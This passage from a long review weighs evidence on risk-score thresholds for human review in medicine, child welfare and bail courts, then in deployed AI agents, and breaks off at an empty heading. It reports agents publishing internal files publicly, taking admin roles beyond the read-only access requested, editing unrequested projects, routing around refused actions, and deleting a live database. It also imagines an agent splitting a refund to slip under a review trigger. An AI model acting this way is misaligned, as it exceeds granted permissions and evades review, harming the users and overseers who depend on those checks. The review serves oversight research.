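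A single test case with an obvious failure may not keep people alert for long. When Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers a task with an obvious failure, the programmers caught 50% of silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 if a correct task came in between. They had caught 39% before seeing any obvious failure, so chance or harder tasks probably explain part of the drop to 1 of 11. Detection also rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

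Epping and colleagues used one test case for every two real ones, a rate that would raise the cost of each real refund review from $5 to $7.50. For a $5,000 refund with a 1% chance of harm, raising the catch rate from 50% to 55% would cover the extra $2.50. If reviewers also become more suspicious, each additional percentage point of wrongly refused refunds would cost about $1 more per review, and the catch rate would have to rise another two points to cover it.

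## Trials and administrative records: score-triggered review in medicine, courts and child welfare

Researchers have also followed real patients, families and defendants whose risk scores influenced how much attention they got.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The second reading catches some cancers that the first misses, but most of the women are healthy and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could pick out the scans that need two readers.

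Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to reading with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI-supported procedure. Software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. It also flagged the top 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back for more tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

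The software's calibration determined which scans scored 10, and the trial used that score as the trigger for a second reader. In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening had scored 10, which supported the choice. Nobody set the cut-off by weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the cost of a reading.

The researchers stated in advance how much error they would tolerate. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the scan. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers than under double reading, a limit they set with the saved workload in mind. At the rate observed under double reading, that limit would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

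*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
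| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit set beforehand, so the trial shows that the new arrangement is acceptable by that standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

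Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway. Others might never have caused harm, and Lång and colleagues list detecting such cancers as a possible side effect to investigate.

A test of the software alone can show how many cancers score 10, but not whether radiologists look less carefully when they see a score of 3. The inexperienced residents in the last section's breast-imaging experiment seem to have done this when scores were falsely low. In MASAI, radiologists read real scans with the scores in front of them, so the results include any such effect. The results also include the effects of the marks and flags, and the trial can't show how much each part helped.

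The results are also specific to the people and software in the trial. Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit read all the scans, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the software without radiologists, found that version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. A clinic that updated the software and kept the same cut-off would therefore be using an arrangement the trial did not test, though probably a better one.

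At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, whatever its score. The trial supports using a score to decide between one reader and two, but provides little evidence about clearing low-scoring scans without any reader.

### Allegheny County's screening score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score for reports of child neglect since August 2016. Call screeners decide which of these reports to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse, so the score affects only the other reports.

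The Allegheny Family Screening Tool draws on records of earlier reports, jail, courts and other county services. It estimates the probability that a court will remove a child from home within two years, then converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the cases in the data used to develop the model, so the score is a ranking rather than a probability. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed.

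At first the tool labelled any report with a removal score of 18 or more a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate. The county has since changed the labels and added a rule for low scores. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes these rules:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
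| 1–12, with every child 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Don't investigate |
| Anything else | The number | None |

Staff can override both defaults and often do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the mandatory label in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

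The tool still changed which families the county investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But among reports that the model would place in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. A company with a fixed number of reviewers might use a score in the same way, to shift their attention towards the highest-ranked cases.

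### When the scores were wrong

A software fault then made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. This created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports.

Screeners and supervisors investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

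A decision that agrees with the corrected score isn't necessarily right, since the corrected score can be wrong too. But the investigators who visited the families never saw any score, and their findings support the corrected scores. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

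These results are more encouraging than the laboratory evidence on automation bias. One likely reason is that the screeners could open the original records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A refund reviewer who sees only an agent's summary of a case has neither advantage.

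The study has limits. Most of the errors were small, and more than half of the families labelled mandatory by mistake still had an investigation. The errors were also not entirely random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### Criticisms of the tool and the county's replies

The main dispute has been about race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reply that the 2022 study compares the workers with a fully automatic system the county never intended to use. They compared the county before and after it adopted the tool, using 79,725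 reports from 2010 to 2019.

Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about White children. Afterwards the gap narrowed by about 3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half. Workers with the tool therefore produced a smaller disparity than workers had without it, which is consistent with the finding that they also reduced the disparity in the tool's recommendations.

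Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, which is a reason for some caution. The design is another, since something else could have changed the gap in the same years. For removals, they also used abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison group and got similar results.

The ACLU objects to some of the score's design choices. Screeners receive one result per household, based on the child with the highest score. In the ACLU's example, a report concerns a 5-year-old who scores 5, but the household falls under the high-risk protocol because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. Under this rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households counted as high risk. The ACLU also criticises the use of records that families can't change. It asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none.

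In *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, Ho and Burke (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the US Justice Department had looked into whether the tool discriminates against parents with disabilities. The county answered that disability data help to predict a child's removal from home, that it had sometimes taken such data out, and that staff can always override the score. In its 2024 review of the research, the county argued that many public concerns did not appear justified, but acknowledged that screeners didn't know how the tool worked and that some felt pressure to follow it.

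The county's answer about prediction leaves open whether removal is the right outcome to predict. Removal depends on what the agency and the courts do, so if they treat some families more harshly than others, a model can learn the difference as risk. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's current web page, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model estimates the likelihood of removal.

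### Randomised trials in other counties

Two trials outside Allegheny measured what happened to the children. In one, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills gave child welfare workers in Larimer County, Colorado, access to a score for some of 4,681 cases, chosen at random. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. These workers received a score without Allegheny's default decisions, so a score can help even when it triggers nothing automatically. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the results suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details in the reports.

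In Northampton County, supervisors used a score to decide which investigations needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign of wider racial gaps.

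Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions fit this pattern. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, and explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. If a company displays a score on every case, its reviewers may therefore use the score only when it is very high or very low.

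### How a policy table turns a score into a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score. One of the best-known scoring tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors, mainly past convictions and missed court dates, plus age. The PSA produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

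None of these results tells the judge what to do. A separate policy table, the Decision Making Framework, combines them with other considerations into a recommendation. An invented and much simplified table might look like this:

| | New-crime score 1–3 | New-crime score 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-court score 1–3 | Release on a promise to return | Cash bail |
| Missed-court score 4–6 | Release with text reminders | Cash bail |

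Statisticians can estimate how often people with a new-crime score of 4 commit another crime, but they can't tell from the data whether cash bail should begin at 4. If 25% of people with that score would commit a new crime, starting bail there means requiring cash from three people who would not for every one who would. Starting it at 5 would spare those three people and accept the fourth person's crime. Berk's ratio of ten false alarms to one miss explicitly answered the same kind of question, but a table like this implies an answer without anyone having to state it.

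The table also reflects a judgement about how missing court compares with committing a crime, since a high risk of missing court leads only to text reminders, while a high risk of a new crime leads to bail. Using cash bail is another choice, because the same amount keeps a poor person in jail and lets a richer one go home. The table does not account for what jail does to someone's job or children.

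*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) treats the PSA's scoring rules and its table as things people could redesign to get better results. Redesigning them requires someone to say how good or bad each result is. A company that maps an agent's risk grades to "allow", "ask" and "refuse" has written the same kind of table and can change it without retraining the model.

### What judges did with the scores

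Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised field trial of such scores, the first according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the numbers determined whether the judge received the PSA. Judges could follow, change or ignore its recommendation.

Judges' bail decisions often differed from the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares cash bail with a signature bond, which requires no money up front. In about 21% of the cases decided without the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash. Giving judges the recommendations did not make their bail decisions more accurate, and following the PSA automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

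*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. This study and the Dane County study concern different courts and algorithms, so neither refutes the other. In Dane County, the PSA tended to be harsher than the judges, and a recommendation that is too harsh gives judges more chances to improve on it.

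Both studies also had to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime outside. Researchers have to estimate this from similar people whom judges released, and the estimate depends on the researchers' assumptions. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, whose researchers recorded everything the judges knew when they decided. This should allow more credible comparisons of judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

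A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that bail decisions changed markedly but releases rose only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Alex Albright found in a 2019 working paper, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, that the racial gap in detention grew after the law. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so White defendants benefited more from the lenient default. Judges also overrode the default for low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff discretion reduced the disparity in the tool's recommendations. Overrides can correct a biased score or add bias to a fair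 one, and a company can tell which is happening only if it records overrides and compares them across groups of customers.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have had less success with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered a model that repeatedly scored every patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one alert in eight would have been for a patient with sepsis.

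A different threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from the rest. Epic has since revised the model.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024) reported better results with another alert, which was switched on in 45 Saudi hospital wards in random order. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. It went off for about 15% of patients, not far below the rate in Michigan, yet deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower after adjustment for other differences. The Michigan study tested a model's predictions, while the Saudi trial tested an alert together with how nurses and doctors responded to it. A high alarm rate is a drawback, but it doesn't alone show that a threshold is useless.

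### What carries over to agents

A review threshold can change which cases an AI agent sends to reviewers, because the agent's next action depends on what happened to its last one. If a reviewer refuses a $900 refund, the agent may propose two refunds of $450, each below a $500 review trigger. It may do this without any intent to deceive, because its task is to resolve the complaint. A cut-off in breast screening can't change the cases in this way, since a mammogram stays the same while a radiologist looks at it. Families and defendants can react to a decision too, but they don't generate dozens of new cases within a minute, as an agent can.

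An agent's errors can also build on one another, whereas in MASAI a mistake on one woman's scan had no effect on the next woman's. An agent that misidentifies a customer at the start of a task may take 20 actions on the wrong account, each of which looks reasonable on its own. A trial that randomised single actions would miss this, so a company would need to randomise whole tasks or customers.

The settings also differ in how often mistakes are discovered. Sweden's cancer registry eventually records most of the cancers that screening missed. A company will hear about some bad refunds from its customers, but it may never learn about a leaked file. When it blocks an action, it doesn't know what would have happened otherwise, which is the same problem the judges face.

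Almost five years passed between the enrolment of MASAI's first participant and the interval cancer results, and by then there was a newer version of Transpara. Companies replace the models behind their agents much more often, so a long trial could end after the tested agent had gone out of use.

Agents have the advantage that experiments on them can be inexpensive. A company choosing between two review thresholds could randomly assign customers to them and, after a month, have people check a sample of refunds from both groups, including refunds nobody had reviewed. Like MASAI, this would measure the agent, the score and the reviewers together. It would work for refunds because the company can usually correct a mistaken one, but not for actions whose first failure would be too harmful to allow.

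## Usage records, interviews and incident reports from deployed agents

Logs from deployed agents show what users approve, interrupt and allow in advance. The logs cover real tasks with real consequences, but users choose their own settings, and nobody has labelled most of the actions as harmful or harmless.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned off all approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a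 question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in interruptions is almost automatic, because a user who has turned off the prompts can no longer stop an action by refusing it and has to interrupt it instead. The logs don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

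New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The figures on automatic approval cover accounts opened after mid-September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people discovering the setting.

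Claude Code has its own threshold for asking the user. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% were requests for approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

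### How much a person sees and how much is irreversible

To study agents beyond Claude Code, the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents. Claude classified each call from its context. It labelled 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way. It labelled only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

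Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations behind these figures. In the cases they could check by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore probably too high, although Claude couldn't see reviews that took place later in a customer's own software. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

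At the average rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would still take eight irreversible ones. The rate for a refund agent would probably be much higher. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. Long tasks with many small edits also count more heavily, because the researchers sampled calls instead of tasks.

Claude also gave each call a risk score from 1 to 10, without fixed criteria for each level. Calls to retrieve patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and calls to trade cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2. Some of the trades may have been simulations, and Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons. Someone whose savings paid for the trades might still consider trading the riskier of the two.

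### Approved prompts and broad permissions

By August 2026, Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's March report. Anthropic again suspects that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 1 in 1,000 prompts concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, almost the same as someone who approved every prompt without reading it.

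At that rate of harm, users who refuse 3% of prompts refuse 30 actions for every one that is harmful, presumably because they often want something done differently. Users also reject 39% of plans, many perhaps for the same reason. To measure carelessness, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests people approve. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured this, but in an artificial setting.

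Users' settings are better evidence of how much they have stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they cover only those with a rule, about 24% of all active users had a rule this broad.

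Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" who allowed every command that began with the word "python".

These rules are much broader than the situations that prompt people to write them. Someone who is tired of approving the same test script may allow all Python scripts, including any that delete files. Yan's participants were far more cautious, choosing "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules, but they had not yet answered hundreds of prompts. They also chose among consequences such as spending money, whereas a rule about Python doesn't specify a consequence.

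### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

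Users chose which mode to work in, and their reasons may have affected the result. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed this advice, the manual group contained more high-stakes work, and serious harm would have been more common there even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The comparison also leaves out sessions that nobody flagged. The invented figures below show why this matters:

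| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but a larger number of harmful sessions. This would happen whenever auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, for example if the safety systems also flagged dangerous actions that the classifier had blocked. If auto mode sessions were flagged less often than manual ones, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

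The grading could also favour auto mode. The classifier is known to sometimes treat a vague request as permission, and a model that grades sessions may make the same mistake. The grader would then count some unrequested harm as requested, mostly in sessions where the classifier had let that harm through.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website. In another, the agent was about to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, a user had asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the classifier catches serious mistakes in real work, but Anthropic selected them and does not list the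 mistakes the classifier missed.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, which they call illustrative:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Refused, then continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

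Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240. The snapshot provides little evidence about safety. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so all seven refusals could be false alarms. Some of the 713 approved actions could also have been harmful, as could some of the 9,280 that the reviewer never examined.

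The sandbox boundary, rather than any estimate of risk, determined which 7.2% of actions went to the reviewer. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on how a company configures the boundary.

### Meta's thresholds for code changes

Meta has published more detail about how it sets a threshold than either of the other two companies. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes to Meta's code can go live without a person reading them first. The number of changes per developer had grown by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

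A statistical model gives each change a risk score, mainly for how likely it is to cause an incident in Meta's live services. Meta then sets the threshold as a percentile, so "P20" means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify. The usual threshold depends on where the change came from:

| Source of the change | Changes that can qualify |
|---|---|
| An engineer | Safest 5% |
| An AI tool without an approved record | Safest 20% |
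| An AI task with an approved record | Safest 50% |
| A fixed, rule-based edit that staff approved in advance | All |

AI tasks with a good record therefore get a much looser threshold than engineers do. To qualify for automatic approval, a task must have caused no incidents in 60 days and have had few of its changes reversed or rejected. Meta also caps each task's daily changes, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000. Each part of the company can set its own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for changes by software agents.

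A language model also reviews every change except the fixed edits. To pass, these changes need a low score, and the model must find no warning signs and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person always reviews open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law. AI-written changes that pass every check go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random, which matters because RADAR selects safe ones. In their example of the risk score's accuracy, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would then cause incidents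 at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even with identical review. Much of the fifty-fold difference may therefore come from the selection.

Meta also relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse. But they give reversal and incident rates only for all RADAR-reviewed changes together, so the safest 25% could hide a higher rate among the newly admitted changes, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. To judge the new threshold, Meta would need the incident rate for that group alone.

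A percentile threshold has another drawback. If agents began to write riskier code and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half of changes would still qualify, even though their average risk had risen. A threshold on the probability of an incident would send more changes to people.

The paper reports that the median time spent waiting for review and under review was 35% lower for changes that people did not review than for changes that they did. It also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero.

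### What practitioners say they would refuse

Logs don't record why someone approved a request. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build software with AI agents, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. About 34% said they skimmed them, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. These answers are more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, although people may understate such habits in self-reports.

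Many also had firm limits:

| Request | Would never grant it |
|---|---:|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Deletion | 23.4% |

Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Most of them cared most about limiting access to sensitive data. These preferences can conflict, because a user who allows all reading and forbids all deletion still lets the agent open a file of passwords.

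Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault, and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that software should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a folder containing several projects and asked it to change one, but it also changed others. This was overreach even though the agent had permission to edit every file it touched.

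The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers recruited many of them through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. All the participants worked in software. Nobody compared their answers with their logs, so it is unknown how many of those who said they would never give an agent full control of a computer have also written a rule that allows every script.

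### How developers choose which risks to control

Agent developers make similar choices for their users. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 agent developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Each ranked five risks to a product by importance, then mapped the causes, consequences and controls for one risk.

Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance, failures in live use, lost users and breaches of regulations. They paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. Similarly, in the refund example in the theory section, the company put the cost of refusing a refund at $100 by counting its own loss and leaving out the customer's.

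Few of their limits were numerical. One developer of an agent for IT support set a minimum performance of 80%, saying that below this level the agent was "actively harming your system". How strict that minimum is depends on what the 80% measures. If it applied to each step and errors were independent, a five-step task would succeed only about a third of the time.

Other developers couldn't measure errors well enough to set such a limit. Ten of the 35 struggled to assess risks at all, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because the controls relied on language models too. Seven had users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Twelve said that restricting an agent to reduce risk can also make it less useful.

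Lee and colleagues chose developers who had already worked on reducing such risks, so the study leaves out teams that ignore them. It also covers only one company and relies on what developers said about their work. It shows how people reason about limits, but not whether those limits prevent harm.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the cases of harm or attack, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%.

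In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. An agent that hasn't noticed the damage has no reason to escalate, so a review trigger that relies on the agent reporting a problem would often fail.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved losses that nobody could fully recover. Anthropic's figure for irreversible actions is 0.8%, but the two are compatible because people report the cases that went badly. The 40% figure also suggests a weakness in labels such as "reversible". Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, which a model may be unable to determine from the command alone.

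The researchers sorted the causes of all 290 reports, and many reports had more than one:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---:|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| The user had turned off approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not make the effect clear | 31 |
| A safeguard in the surrounding software failed | 147 |
| The software's fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 |

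Approval fatigue therefore explains only part of the damage, since even an attentive reviewer can't judge a command whose effects the prompt doesn't show. Overly strict rules can also cause harm when people respond by switching them off. One user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The user needed an exception only for that task, but the protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

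Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and asking in advance only about sensitive files. In their tests, agents that could inspect and undo their own changes repaired hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user. With this approach, the user reviews a command's effects instead of the command itself, although a leak can't be undone.

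The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. Most reports came from GitHub, a site for programmers, so they probably underrepresent damage to less technical users. They also mostly leave out harm that nobody noticed.

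### A deleted database

Individual incidents can show which step failed. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. Most reports rely on an account by the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, and they differ on the agent's task. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) writes that the agent was working with the code editor Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

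The first safeguard to fail was a written instruction. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the agent quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose clearly did. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of why it acted. But if the agent did make that guess, a risk score might not have helped, because deleting a test volume is fairly harmless.

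The permissions failed next. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, that someone had created to manage website addresses. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Railway gave every such token full permissions, including the ability to delete data. A token limited to managing website addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

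The deletion then went ahead without human review. Railway already delayed deletions that customers made through its website, but it immediately carried out those requested by software. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

Railway later recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to requests from software, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The delay greatly reduces the harm from a mistaken deletion (H in the earlier formulas), provided someone notices within two days, but it doesn't change the probability of one (p).

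### A disputed outage at Amazon

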